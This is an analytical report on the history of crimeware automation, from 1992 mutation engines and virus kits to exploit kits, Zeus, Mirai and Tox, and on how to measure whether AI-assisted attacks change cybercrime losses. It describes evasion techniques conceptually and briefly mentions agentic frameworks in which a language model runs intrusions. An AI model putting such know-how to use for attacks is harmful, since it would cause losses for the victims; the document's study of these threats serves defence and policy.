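# What Earlier Crimeware Automation Predicts About AI Help for Attackers

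## Crimeware, attack kits and the question about AI

Crimeware is software made or sold for committing crime. It includes malware, such as viruses and programs that steal passwords, and the tools that produce malware or deliver it to victims. Since about 1990, programmers have written tools that automate parts of computer attacks, and security companies and journalists have repeatedly warned that the latest tool would bring more attacks than defenders could handle. AI systems that write code and operate computers have revived the warning. Anyone judging the danger from AI has to decide how far to trust the record of the earlier tools, which covers more than thirty years, as a guide.

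A kit is a packaged tool that lets a buyer carry out a step of an attack without knowing how the tool works. In 2006 a Russian website sold one called WebAttacker for under $20, and according to eWeek's *do it yourself spyware kit sells for 20*, the price included technical support. A builder is a program that generates customised copies of a piece of malware from a menu of options. Early in 2006, researchers at the security firm Sunbelt Software found a builder for making new variants of a program that stole card numbers and bank log-ins.

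### The steps of an attack

A criminal who attacks computers for money has to find a target, get in, stay in, take something of value and turn it into money, and gets nothing if any one step fails. To steal from online bank accounts, for example, the criminal has to find people who bank online, install a program on their machines, keep antivirus software from removing it, capture the log-ins, and move the money to an account where someone can withdraw it before the bank reverses the payment.

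Few criminals do all of this themselves. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) traces the suppliers behind a modest scheme, the sale of fake designer handbags to Twitter users. The spammer buys fake accounts in bulk. The account supplier pays other people for proxy servers that disguise where the sign-ups come from, for human workers who solve the "prove you are not a robot" puzzles, and for banks of foreign SIM cards that pass the text-message checks. Separate businesses provide the web address and the hosting. An affiliate programme, a company that pays the spammer a commission for bringing in buyers, processes the card payment and arranges delivery.

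Each type of kit automates a different part of such a chain.

Attackers use exploit kits for *getting in*. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control. An exploit kit is a package on a web server that tries several browser exploits on each visitor and installs malware when one works. WebAttacker, an early example, came with ready-made spam on topical subjects, such as bird flu, to draw people to the infected page.

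The problem for virus writers around 1990 was *staying in*. Antivirus programs searched files for signatures, fixed patterns of code that occur in known viruses. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) explained that "polymorphic" viruses defeated that search because their code changed each time they encrypted themselves. A mutation engine is code that gives this ability to any virus. A Bulgarian programmer known as Dark Avenger released the best-known one in early 1992. The same newspaper's *Bulgarian ‘Dark Avenger’ Part of East-Bloc Legacy* reported that he put it on several computer bulletin boards with instructions and a telephone number for support. Virus construction kits followed in August 1992. *1992 Michelangelo*, a chapter of the antivirus firm Dr. Solomon Software's history of the field, judged that these kits let anyone who could use a computer write a virus.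 Some viruses told a joke and others destroyed data, but hardly anybody made money from them. This earliest case therefore has no final step, which limits what it can teach about crime for profit.

A banking trojan *takes something of value*. The best-known, Zeus, captured log-ins when the user of an infected machine visited a bank on its list, and it could also alter the bank's page in the browser to ask for a PIN or a one-time password. SecurityWeek's *Attack Toolkits Dominating the Threat Landscape*, which covers a report by the security company Symantec, described criminal organisations licensing Zeus much as firms license office software.

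Denial-of-service attacks fit the sequence less neatly, because the attacker never enters the victim's system but floods it with traffic from hijacked machines. KrebsOnSecurity (2016) described Mirai, malware that hijacked these machines automatically, after its author published the source code. Mirai scanned the internet for cameras, video recorders and routers that still had their factory passwords. Operators of such networks can sell attacks to customers who have no hijacked machines of their own.

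Ransomware kits automate later steps of the crime than other kits do. Ransomware encrypts the victim's files so that the criminal can demand payment to restore them. McAfee's *Meet 'Tox'* examined one such kit in May 2015. Tox's customers chose a ransom amount on a website and received a finished program. The site then tracked infections and payments and kept 20 per cent. Tox automated the collection of the money, but customers still had to get the program onto other people's computers.

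Some steps are easier to expand than others. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) reviews earlier measurements and concludes that accounts, traffic and servers are cheap and criminals can readily get more of them, while ways of turning an attack into money are scarce, subject to identity checks and slow to grow. One of the studies it draws on found that a handful of banks cleared the vast majority of purchases from spam advertisements. Where that pattern holds, cashing out limits how much crime can be done, and a tool that speeds up the earlier steps may add little to the total. However, the measurements come largely from spam and online pharmacies, where customers pay by card, so the pattern may not apply to Tox, which collected its ransoms in Bitcoin.

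### From craft to service

Kits are one stage in a longer change in how criminals organise their work. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) begins its history in the 1980s and early 1990s, when a tiny number of fairly skilled people built their own tools, met on bulletin boards and broke into company and government networks, often with surprising success. Attacks were few, but many did serious damage.

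The web brought in newcomers during the 1990s. Hughes and colleagues compare the result to a craft with apprentices. Beginners, whom the more experienced called "skids", ran other people's tools, which they barely understood, and some learned the trade that way. People shared these tools with one another, as they had shared the Mutation Engine.

People then began to sell these tools. The early commercial versions were hard to use, so a trade in helping customers configure and run them also developed. As the tools became more standard, their makers found that they could earn more by running the tools themselves and charging for access, with help included. This became cybercrime-as-a-service, in which specialists sell or rent out single steps of a crime. The change had begun by 2006, when a researcher at the security firm Websense told Network Computing, in *Hacker Kit Use Surges, Means More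 Malicious Sites*, that kit sellers would also infect websites and collect stolen data for customers. He called this a "managed insecurity service". By his count, about 15 per cent of sites designed to steal information contained code from a kit, up from 5 per cent in a smaller sample near the end of 2005.

Prices rose and then fell as this market grew. According to Symantec, WebAttacker sold for $15 in 2006 and Zeus 2.0 for up to $8,000 in 2010. By then, sellers offered subscriptions and used anti-piracy measures against customers who did not pay. Competition from SpyEye, a cheaper rival, then pushed the price of Zeus down to around $500, according to SecurityWeek's *Understanding the Evolution of Cybercrime to Predict its Future*. The leak of Zeus's source code in 2011 made it effectively free.

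The services also changed who does the work. *Crime is boring*, a study of the labour behind these businesses, describes tedious maintenance jobs that operators hand to poorly paid contractors. *Plug and Prey?* (2018) calls the same development commoditisation, in which specialised suppliers offer capabilities and resources as standard goods and criminals can outsource whatever they cannot do themselves. Thomas and colleagues, who had studied these markets for a decade, still called it an open question in 2015 how many criminals bought their attacks in pieces.

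Hughes and colleagues argue that the criminal underground almost never invents new kinds of exploit or new technology, because it lacks the research money and equipment. Academics, security companies and government agencies do that work. Criminals are good at adapting mature tools and finding ways to make money from them, though they tend to adapt them slowly.

### Five earlier cases

The table lists five kinds of tool, each with an early or well-known example and a fear that somebody voiced when it appeared. Another source is *Zeus source code leaked* (2011), a notice of the leak in the trade publication Virus Bulletin.

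| Case | Example and date | Step automated | Fear voiced at the time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation engines and virus kits | Mutation Engine, 1992 | Staying in: hiding from scanners (the kits: writing the virus) | The engine would encourage others to write polymorphic viruses | The Christian Science Monitor |
| Exploit kits | WebAttacker, 2006 | Getting in | Technical skill would no longer keep anyone out of cybercrime | eWeek |
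| Banking-trojan builders | Zeus source code, leaked 2011 | Taking bank log-ins | Malware writers would improve the code and the threat would spread | Virus Bulletin |
| Rented denial-of-service attacks | Mirai source code, released 2016 | Assembling hijacked devices and flooding the target | Many new networks of hijacked devices would flood the internet with attacks | KrebsOnSecurity |
| Ransomware-as-a-service | Tox, 2015 | Locking files and collecting the ransom | Others would copy the model, with more skill | McAfee |

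Most of these fears assumed that the skill required had kept the number of attackers small, so a tool that supplied the skill would increase the number of attackers and victims. In January 2011, a Symantec executive predicted more crime and more victims because kits let "even a malicious novice" launch an attack. *IOCTA 2015* (2015), the yearly threat assessment from the European police agency Europol, presented it as established fact that services let a broad base of unskilled criminals mount attacks out of proportion to their ability.

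Several of these warnings came from companies that sell protection, and the industry had exaggerated before. According to Dr. Solomon's history, an American antivirus vendor forecast that a virus named Michelangelo would bring down five million computers on 6 March 1992. Between 5,000 and 10,000 went down. The vendors credited their own warning for the low number. Warnings that prompt people to act are hard to judge afterwards, and in this case nobody can now check how many infections the rush to buy antivirus software removed beforehand.

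Symantec attributed 61 per cent of the web-based threat activity it detected to attack kits. That figure measures how popular kits were among attackers, but not how much harm they added, because some attackers would otherwise have written their own code or bought something else. The quantity that matters is uplift, the extra harm attackers achieve with a tool compared with what they would have achieved without it. Nobody can observe uplift directly, because nobody can see what the same attackers would have done without the tool.

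### Two expectations about AI

Some people expect AI to be one more kit that defenders will absorb. A tool counts as absorbed if losses, adjusted for growth in computer use, did not rise lastingly after it appeared, however much defenders spent to hold them down. The case for this view starts from the fact that most cybercrime needs little programming. Scripts, website templates and working malware already circulate, so criminals are not short of the code that AI would write for them. Administration, dealing with customers and cashing out hold them back, and police and internet companies keep interrupting all three. Criminals who use the same method also compete for the same victims, which limits the gains from a successful method. Hughes and colleagues call a future of this kind "Vibercrime". In it, skilled criminals work a little faster but lose part of that gain checking the AI's code,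 beginners produce a glut of fragile products that they cannot repair, and the business of cybercrime stays much as it was.

The opposing expectation is that AI will replace skilled labour itself, which would make the record of earlier crimeware misleading. A kit does the one thing its author wrote it to do. Someone still has to choose the targets, join the steps together and work out what to do when a step fails, and the limited supply of people who can do this has limited the damage from every kit so far. An AI system that could do their work would not be confined to one step, and it might also take over the dull administrative labour on which the more relaxed view relies. Detection would also become harder, because defenders catch much mass-produced crime when the same phishing text or fraudulent page turns up thousands of times, and generated material can differ for every victim.

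Hughes and colleagues also describe a version of this future, called "Stand-Alone Complex", in which a "crime-gang-in-a-box" runs with little supervision and changes the industry as thoroughly as the move to services did. They present it as a hypothetical for comparison, and even there they expect people to remain necessary and rival operators to fight over infected machines, servers and payment channels. Their reading of criminal forums, with data up to mid-2026, was much closer to the modest case. Those data end at about the time agentic attack frameworks came into use. These frameworks let a language model plan and run the steps of an intrusion with little human input.

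The two camps disagree mainly about which step limits cybercrime and whether AI can ease that limit. If criminals are short of ways to cash out, a system that breaks into computers faster will mostly produce stolen data that nobody can sell. If they are short of skilled labor, the same system could cause a shift, meaning a lasting rise in adjusted losses or in what defenders must spend to hold them steady. The answer may well differ between ransomware and bank theft, because the money leaves the victim by a different route.

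A forecaster who reasons from a reference class collects past cases that resemble the new one and uses the share that ended in a given way as a starting probability. The forecaster then raises or lowers that probability to account for how the new case differs.

People who see AI as another kit compare it with the five tools in the table. Those who see it as a replacement for skilled labour would compare it with larger changes, such as the shift from craft to service, or would say that no past case is similar enough to use. The set of kits is also small, so changing the verdict on any one of the five moves the starting probability by twenty percentage points.

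## Defining and measuring a shift between attackers and defenders

Any judgement of a crimeware kit depends on which quantity is counted: variants of a tool, attempted attacks, successful attacks, victims' financial losses, or spending on defence. Writers on cybercrime use these five almost interchangeably, even though one can rise steeply while another barely changes.

The number of malware variants is easy to count but is a poor measure of harm. A builder can produce thousands of slightly different copies of one program, and a gang may send each victim a fresh copy just to get past antivirus software. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) found that published counts of malware types, phishing sites and attackers were persistently too high. Some police forces had concluded that the problem was too diffuse to tackle, although a few gangs were behind many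 of the incidents. Counts of infected computers can also be too high, because a machine whose internet address changes can be counted several times. When Dutch police shut down Bredolab, a network of hijacked computers, it was said to include 30 million machines, but the evidence suggested about 3 million.

### Losses as a product

A simple identity links attempts, successes and losses:

losses = attempts × success rate × take per success

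The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. The take per success is the average amount a victim loses, which may be far more than the criminal gains. Anderson and colleagues compare this to a thief who strips lead from a church roof, earning a little cash but leaving a repair bill in the tens of thousands.

Suppose that a kit comes on the market and the figures for one type of crime change as follows.

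| | Before the kit | After the kit | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| Success rate | 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.12 |
| Successful attacks | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| Take per success | $500 | $450 | 0.9 |
| Losses | $500,000 | $540,000 | 1.08 |

A security company that counts attempts would correctly report a tenfold increase, but the harm, measured by victims' total losses, rises by 8 per cent.

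The table doesn't show why the success rate fell. The kit's new customers may have been incompetent, so that most of their attacks failed without any extra effort from defenders and the kit made very little difference. Or the newcomers may have been as capable as the existing attackers, and defenders had to buy better filters to stop them. At the old success rate, ten million attempts would have cost victims $4.5 million. If defenders raised their yearly spending from $1 million to $3 million to prevent that, the combined cost of losses and defence rose from $1.5 million to $3.54 million. The filters were worth buying because they prevented almost $4 million of losses, but society is still about $2 million a year worse off than before the kit.

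A kit can be absorbed and still cause a shift, because a lasting rise in defence spending can amount to a shift but has no bearing on whether the kit was absorbed. The kit that forced defenders to buy filters did both, if growth accounts for the extra 8 per cent. Neither label applies if losses rose after a kit appeared but for an unrelated reason.

Both tests require a lasting rise. Before looking at the data, a forecaster should decide how long a rise must last to count. A jump of a few months is to be expected while defenders catch up with a new tool.

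### Adjusting for growth

Criminals have more to steal when more people are online with more money to spend there, so cybercrime counts need to be adjusted for the size of the internet. Jardine (2015), in *Global Cyberspace Is Safer than You Think*, explains this adjustment by comparing a town of 1,000 people that has 100 violent crimes a year with a city of 100,000 that has 1,000. The city has ten times as many crimes, but a resident's risk is one in 100, compared with one in ten in the town.

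Jardine applied this reasoning to internet data from 2008 to 2014. Counting per internet user sometimes reversed the trend. For example, the yearly number of newly found software flaws rose by 18 per cent in total but fell by 37 per cent per user. In other cases, the increase was only smaller. Web attacks counted by the security firm Kaspersky grew about 60-fold in total and about 32-fold per user, although the rate per user began to fall after 2012.

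The divisor has to suit the thing counted, and some of Jardine's do so better than others. Dividing attacks by users gives something like a personal risk, but dividing flaws by users does not, because one flaw in a popular browser exposes everyone who runs it. Jardine would have preferred to divide by the number of programs in use, but nobody knows that number. He also divided the average cost of a data breach by the size of the internet economy, a ratio that can fall while total losses grow if breaches become more common. His cost data left out breaches of more than 100,000 records, which are among the most damaging.

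Money losses are usually better divided by the value of online payments, but the number of users will do if nothing else is available. If the kit in the example arrived while the number of users grew from 1 million to 1.2 million, losses per user fell from 50 cents to 45 cents.

### The missing counterfactual

Adjusting for growth rules out only one of the rival explanations for a change in losses. Other factors that affect crime losses always change too, so comparing losses before and after a kit appears can't isolate the kit's uplift.

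Clayton (2019), in *Plus Ça Change*, a talk on seven years of change in cybercrime, gives examples in both directions. Estimated losses from telephone fraud fell from $40 billion to $29.2 billion, which Clayton attributes to cheaper calls. A firm that had sold telephone companies a defensive product in those years might have credited its product with the fall.

By contrast, losses from business email compromise rose. In this fraud, someone poses as a supplier or chief executive and persuades staff to send money. Complaints to the FBI's reporting centre rose from 2,417 in 2014 to 20,373 in 2018, and reported losses rose from $226 million to $1,298 million. Splitting total losses into the number of successes and the average loss shows that reported successes grew more than eightfold, while the average loss fell from about $93,500 to $63,700. Part of the growth may reflect victims' greater readiness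 to report. If a malware kit had been released in 2014, analysts could have wrongly blamed it for the increase, even though the fraud works by deceiving employees.

Comparing types of crime can reduce the uncertainty, because if a kit serves one type, losses from that type should change differently from losses from other types. A sudden event, such as an arrest or the release of a tool's source code, also allows a clearer before-and-after comparison than the slow spread of a tool.

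### What the cost studies found

A 2011 report by the contractor Detica for the UK Cabinet Office estimated that cybercrime cost Britain £27 billion a year, including £21 billion to companies. Few experts believed the estimate, and the Ministry of Defence asked Anderson and colleagues what the evidence would support.

For each type of crime, they looked for the best available figure and scaled between Britain and the world using Britain's share of world output, about 5 per cent. They separated four amounts: criminals' revenue, victims' direct losses, indirect losses (such as sales that never happen because people distrust online payment) and the cost of defence. The cost to society is the sum of the last three. It excludes criminals' revenue because victims' losses already include it.

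Tax and welfare fraud, old crimes that people now commit through online forms, cost each citizen a few hundred dollars a year. Card fraud and similar crimes that the internet has transformed cost a few tens of dollars. Each common type of new computer crime, such as selling fake antivirus software, brought in only tens of cents per citizen, and all of them together brought in perhaps a couple of dollars. The indirect and defence costs of these new crimes were at least ten times what the criminals earned. In the most extreme case, the network behind a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while spending on spam prevention probably exceeded $1 billion.

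*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019) repeated the exercise, with six of the original eight authors and three new ones. By then, victim surveys had established that about half of all property crime took place online. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of payments, so the unadjusted figure is misleading. The overall pattern had barely changed, with new computer crimes still costing tens of cents per citizen and defence costing tens of dollars. Clayton, who worked on both studies, put the 2012 defence figure at about $100 a person, which suggests that nobody knows it precisely.

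If defence costs many times what criminals earn, most of the damage from a kit can be spending on the filters, updates and repairs it makes necessary, which loss figures don't include. But the defence figures are the weakest. Anderson and colleagues estimated that companies spent $10 billion a year on general defences, and warned that probably only the order of magnitude was right. They found it difficult to divide defence costs among types of crime, and dividing them among individual kits would be harder still. They refused to add up their table because the total would mix sound figures with guesses. For the five earlier cases, evidence about losses will therefore usually be firmer than evidence about defence.

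The income of kit makers is a poor measure of how much they help attackers. Anderson and colleagues estimated that businesses that infected computers to order took in about $2.5 million a year, too little to include in their table. They nevertheless thought that the markets in crimeware and related services had enabled significant growth in other crimes since the mid-2000s.

### Why loss surveys mislead

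Many published totals rest on surveys that ask people how much they lost. Florêncio and Herley, in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, explain how one respondent can determine the result. If 1,000 respondents represent a population of 200 million, each one represents 200,000 people. If one respondent claims to have lost $50,000, the national estimate goes up by $10 billion, whether or not the claim is true.

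In 2006, the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed about 5,000 people on identity theft. The analysts discarded two answers, one because it did not describe identity theft and one because it contradicted the record. Keeping both would have added $37.3 billion to the survey's estimate, roughly tripling it.

Large errors like these push the total up instead of cancelling out, because someone who lost $500 can report $50,000, but nobody can report a loss below zero. Even honest answers can make the estimate unreliable, because a few victims bear most of the losses. In a 2007 phishing survey by the research firm Gartner, the median loss was $200 and the mean $857. The estimate will swing from year to year depending on whether the sample happens to include one very heavy loser.

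Victims may also be more willing to respond than other people. Florêncio and Herley consider a case where half of victims reply but only a tenth of everyone else does. If 1 per cent of the population are victims, victims then make up nearly 5 per cent of the replies.

A survey with these faults could not detect the 8 per cent rise in the worked example and might well miss a doubling. Asking people whether they were victims is safer than asking how much they lost, because no single yes-or-no answer can outweigh thousands of others. Bank records avoid the sampling problem but may omit losses that banks have pushed onto shops and cardholders. Anderson and colleagues suspected that this explained part of the fall in British banks' reported card losses after 2008.

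### When both sides invest more

A forecast also has to account for what happens when attackers and defenders both get better tools. The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Many writers treat it as a fixed ratio, which implies that if $1 million spent on attack beats $3 million spent on defence, then $2 million should beat $6 million.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, argue that the ratio can change as spending grows. They write the expected success of an attack as a function F(A, D) of the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, then ask how much D an attacker can overcome per unit of A as both increase. In their models of ground invasions and of the search for unknown software flaws, growth in both investments helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

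Defence can be like building a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because an invader can walk around it, so the second half is worth much more than the first. While defences are patchy, extra resources help attackers find the gaps. Once defenders can cover almost everything, further investment leaves few gaps to find.

In software, too, attackers can gain at first and then lose that gain as both sides get better at finding flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search independently, each with probability p of finding any given flaw. Defenders fix what they find, so attackers can use only the flaws that they find and defenders miss, on average 100 × p × (1 − p). Attackers have an average of 9 usable flaws when p is 10 per cent, 25 when it is 50 per cent, and 9 again when it is 90 per cent.

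Garfinkel and Dafoe mention that AI could push both sides along this curve by finding more flaws. But their result depends on defenders covering the whole territory. After finding a flaw, defenders must still get the repair onto every computer, and new software keeps adding flaws. The argument is weaker still for fraud that deceives people, because there is no finite list of weaknesses to repair. The success rate is also only one of the three factors in the loss identity, so a change in it might not change losses.

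Researchers also disagree about whether an overall balance exists. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, objects to sweeping claims that cyberspace favours attackers. She subtracts an operation's cost to each side from its value to that side, compares the results, and argues that the balance depends on particular organisations' skills and technologies. A Belfer Center policy brief based on her article attributes much of the attackers' apparent advantage to their simpler goals and to poor management by defenders. Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment, probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran.

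On Slayton's view, we should judge a kit's effect separately for each crime and each group of victims. A better exploit kit could raise losses among people who put off updating their browsers but make no difference to a company that updates every machine within a day.

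## Mutation engines and virus construction kits, 1990 to 2001

Virus writers of the early 1990s seldom made money from their work, so nobody has useful loss figures for the tools they used. The nearest substitute is the number of infections per thousand computers, which IBM recorded in a large group of companies for six years up to 1995. The best-known mutation engine and the first popular virus construction kits came out during that period.

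### Signatures and the Mutation Engine

A typical virus of the late 1980s copied the same instructions into every program it infected. To make a signature, antivirus researchers looked for a sequence of bytes that occurred in every copy of the virus and in no other program. Searching whole files for hundreds of signatures was slow on the computers of the time, so companies found shortcuts. Nachenberg (1997) explains in *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* that most viruses were smaller than 4 kilobytes and sat at the beginning or end of a program. A scanner could therefore catch the vast majority by reading less than 8 kilobytes of each file.

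Virus writers responded with encryption. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a short decryption routine that unscrambles the body when the infected program runs. The virus uses a new key for each infection, so the body looks different every time. The decryption routine can't be scrambled, because the computer has to run it first. In most encrypted viruses the routine was identical in every copy, so antivirus companies took their signatures from it.

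A mutation engine removes this last fixed part by writing a new decryption routine each time the virus copies itself. The new routine does the same job as the old one with different instructions. The decrypted virus body never changes, but a scanner that looks only at the file on disk has no constant sequence to search for.

Dark Avenger's Mutation Engine was about 2 kilobytes, and a virus writer could attach it to an existing virus. The antivirus researcher Howard Fuhs quotes the documentation of an early version, dated 17 August 1991. Its licence allowed free use of the engine, but only in viruses. Most antivirus companies first saw the engine early in 1992.

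John McAfee, whose company sold one of the most popular virus scanners, called the Mutation Engine (MtE) "the next major nightmare" in an interview in *Software Hard Sell* (Quittner, 1992). Antivirus researchers expected a flood of viruses that used it, according to *1992 Michelangelo*. In *MtE (Mutation Engine) Review*, Yetiser (1992) was more worried about imitators. He wrote that keeping up with new signatures was hard but manageable, but that keeping up with many different engines would not be.

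### How the scanners did

Some scanners were already bad at finding polymorphic viruses. In June 1992, Virus Bulletin (1992) published a test of scanners on 150 files infected with such viruses. VISCAN found all 150, Central Point Anti-Virus 60 per cent and UTSCAN 13 per cent. The test set had hardly changed since October 1991, so most of the viruses in it were older ones that didn't use Dark Avenger's engine.

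Yetiser tested the engine by infecting 1,000 files with each of two viruses that used it, then running two leading commercial scanners and his own detector on them. All three found every copy of the first virus. On the second, the commercial scanners scored about 93.5 per cent and his detector scored 100. Yetiser counted a copy as a failure if the scanner raised the alarm but named the wrong virus, and most of the commercial scanners' failures were of this kind. One scanner overlooked three of the 1,000 files, and the other overlooked none. The scanner that overlooked three also had a fast mode, in which it missed every copy.

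Vesselin Bontchev, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, got less reassuring results. Most scanners in his tests missed some infected files, occasionally as many as 10 per cent, according to *Hunting for Metamorphic*, a later paper on viruses that rewrite their whole code. At that rate, undetected infections build up with repeated cleaning. Suppose that 1,000 files are infected and the scanner finds 900. The owner replaces those 900 with clean copies, the remaining 100 infect them again, and the scanner misses another 90. After seven rounds, more than half of the files have infections that the scanner misses.

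Antivirus specialists disagreed about whether a scanner had to find every possible copy, and Virus Bulletin (1992) devoted a September editorial to the dispute. In a newsgroup post, Stolz (1992) quotes Bontchev's explanation that a test can only prove a scanner unreliable, because even one that has caught every copy so far might miss the next. Stolz thought a proof of reliability might be possible, but only by working out everything the engine could produce.

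The engine nevertheless disappointed virus writers. Alan Solomon, a British antivirus developer, said he had broken it within 24 hours, though Virus Bulletin reported this boast with some scepticism about his general confidence. The better companies quickly shipped a detector that found 90 to 99 per cent of copies, then a second that found them all. Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus firm Certus, told The Christian Science Monitor that he looked for signs of the engine and ignored the virus attached to it. This gave defenders an advantage few people had expected, because a scanner that recognised the engine's output could detect every virus that used it, including viruses nobody had written yet. *1992 Michelangelo* puts the number of viruses that ever used the engine at a dozen or two, and a later introduction to Yetiser's report puts it at 33.

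Not everyone had a good scanner, though. A *Comparative Review* from about mid-1994 found that Microsoft Anti-Virus, which came free with Microsoft's operating system, detected 9.7 per cent of polymorphic samples. If scanners alone had prevented mutation engines from causing an epidemic, users of that product should have been badly affected.

### Running the virus in a simulated computer

The first detectors for polymorphic viruses were algorithmic. A researcher took an engine apart, worked out what its decryption routines had in common and wrote a small program to recognise them. Yetiser needed three such programs for Dark Avenger's engine, plus an ordinary signature for the copies it left unencrypted by chance.

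Nachenberg (1996) wrote in *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses*, a paper for the security company Symantec, that writing a detector by hand for a single polymorphic virus could occupy an antivirus company for days or months. These detectors also slowed the scanner, and they sometimes raised false alarms because legitimate programs can contain similar instructions. Many companies had too few engineers to assign any to a small minority of viruses.

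Emulation, which several companies added to their scanners in about 1995 and 1996, made most of this work unnecessary. An emulator is a simulated computer inside the scanner, where a suspect program can run without harming the real machine. If the program is infected, the decryption routine starts first and unscrambles the body of the virus. It has to do this for the virus to run, however elaborate the encryption is. At intervals the scanner searches the simulated memory for signatures, and an ordinary signature works because the unscrambled body is the same in every copy.

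Deciding when to stop the emulator is difficult, because most files are clean and a clean program never reveals a virus, however long it runs. Nachenberg estimated that running each program for five minutes would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but nobody would put up with such a slow scanner. Stopping after the first 15 instructions would be fast, but a virus could avoid detection by starting with instructions that do nothing. In 1997, antivirus companies still had no agreed way to set the limit. Some viruses also depended on the quirks of a particular processor, and simulating every type would have meant running each program about 20 times.

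Even so, emulation reversed the balance of effort. Virus writers often spent weeks or months on an elaborate engine, and a researcher with an emulator could add detection for it in minutes or hours. Nachenberg worked for Symantec, which sold the technology, so his account may be flattering. But he listed classes of virus that it could not detect, and admitted that these might be no harder to write than the ones it could detect.

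### The construction kits

The Mutation Engine still required someone to write a virus, but the construction kits of 1992 removed that requirement. The Virus Creation Laboratory, or VCL, let the user choose from menus what the virus would infect and what it would do. Its rival, the Phalcon/Skism Mass-Produced Code Generator, or PS-MPC, worked from a settings file and produced source code for the user to compile. Both were builders in the sense used for later crimeware, except that they were free. Phalcon/Skism was a group of virus writers who published a magazine and competed for reputation. Under the rules of its 1992 virus-writing contest, which Virus Bulletin reprinted with some mockery, every entrant would get a subscription to the magazine.

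Within a year, people had made dozens of viruses with the two kits, and antivirus collections eventually held hundreds of PS-MPC variants. Viruses from the same kit shared much of their code, so a scanner could often recognise a whole family at once. In 1999 the Virus Test Center at Hamburg was still testing scanners against viruses from a later generator, VKIT, and against a virus that used Dark Avenger's engine.

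The kits did not produce an obvious jump in the number of viruses. *About the Virus Problem*, which sorts PC viruses by year of authorship, lists 1,260 for 1992, 1,082 for 1993 and 2,730 for 1994. The count fell in the first full year after the kits came out, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lack of skill had been holding virus writers back, although many of the dates are uncertain.

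Very few of these viruses reached the public. White, Kephart and Chess (1995) found in *Computer Viruses* that less than 10 per cent of the thousands of known viruses had turned up in a real incident among the companies IBM monitored. In the year to mid-1995, ten viruses caused over two-thirds of incidents, and most of the hundred others appeared only once. IBM did not count kit-made viruses separately, but all the top ten infected the boot sector, the part of a disk that a computer reads when it starts. VCL and PS-MPC made viruses that infect program files, so neither kit can have produced any of the ten.

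### Why most viruses failed to spread

IBM's researchers recorded the date, the virus and the number of machines affected for each incident in a fixed population of several hundred thousand PCs. They counted each entry of a virus into an organisation as one incident, however many PCs it went on to infect. This separated the spread of viruses in the outside world from the monitored companies' ability to contain them.

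*How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, by Kephart and White, reports early results up to the end of 1991. IBM had collected more than 700 viruses and seen 15 to 20 per cent of them in incidents. In the last quarter of 1991, about one PC in 1,000 caught a virus from outside the company. The size of the average incident fell from 3.4 PCs, when the companies were first introducing antivirus software and central reporting, to 1.6 in 1991.

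*Measuring and Modeling Computer Virus Prevalence* (1993), by the same two researchers, combined incident data with models from the study of infectious disease. In these models, each infected computer passes the virus on at the birth rate, *b*, and someone discovers and removes the infection at the death rate, *d*. A virus can spread widely only if *b* is greater than *d*, a condition called the epidemic threshold.

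The simplest version assumes that any computer is equally likely to exchange disks with any other. If *i* is the share of computers infected, new infections appear at the rate *b* × *i* × (1 − *i*), because only clean machines can catch the virus, and old ones disappear at the rate *d* × *i*. The two balance when

*i* = 1 − *d*/*b*

A virus whose birth rate is five times its death rate would therefore settle at 80 per cent of all computers. To settle at one computer in 1,000, a virus would need a birth rate only about 0.1 per cent higher than its death rate, and it would be a strange coincidence if the two rates were that close for many viruses.

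Kephart and White changed two assumptions to fit what they saw. People swap disks mainly with a few colleagues, so a virus often reaches computers that are already infected, and its growth is much slower than exponential. Well-run companies also check neighbouring machines when they find an infection. Kephart and White called this a "kill signal", and it could explain why so few of the companies' computers were infected.

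The model may also explain why the kits mattered so little. A construction kit adds new viruses, but if each is below the threshold, making more of them doesn't help any of them spread. A mutation engine can reduce the death rate only where a scanner would otherwise have found the virus, and it doesn't make people exchange more disks.

Other forecasters had expected much faster growth. Peter Tippett, an antivirus entrepreneur, predicted that every virus would multiply exponentially until about 20 per cent of computers had it. Kephart and White showed how easily such a forecast could go wrong by fitting an exponential curve to three quarters of their own 1990 data. The curve implied a ninefold rise in incidents by the end of 1991, but the actual rise was 2.5-fold. Newspapers misread a survey in which 63 per cent of *organisations* had encountered a virus as meaning 63 per cent of users, which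 overstated the problem about a thousandfold. Bates (1993), in *The Real Virus Problem*, blamed the antivirus industry's marketing for hiding the true extent of the problem under pseudo-scientific projections.

By 1995, after three years of mutation engines and virus construction kits, White and colleagues still reported about one incident per 1,000 PCs per quarter in well-prepared companies, roughly the same rate as at the end of 1991.

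White and colleagues found that antivirus software kept incidents small inside companies but did not explain the worldwide trends. Scanners could detect all the common viruses, yet boot viruses kept spreading while file viruses almost died out. The researchers attributed the difference to Microsoft Windows. A typical file virus stopped Windows from starting, so the user had to remove it, whereas most boot viruses caused no obvious trouble. The kits had automated the production of file viruses, which the move to Windows was already making obsolete. This conclusion is more believable because it ran against the commercial interest of IBM, which sold antivirus software. The main weakness of the data is that it came from companies with better defences than homes and universities, which may have fared worse.

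### The Anna Kournikova worm

White and colleagues warned in 1995 that wider networking could make the problem much worse, and it did. Annual surveys by ICSA Labs, a security testing company, put infections at 10 per 1,000 PCs per month in early 1996 and 91 in early 2000. Such surveys are less reliable than IBM's records and count different things, but a ninefold increase is hard to dismiss. Much of the increase came from viruses in documents and from worms (programs that send themselves from computer to computer), which now travelled by email.

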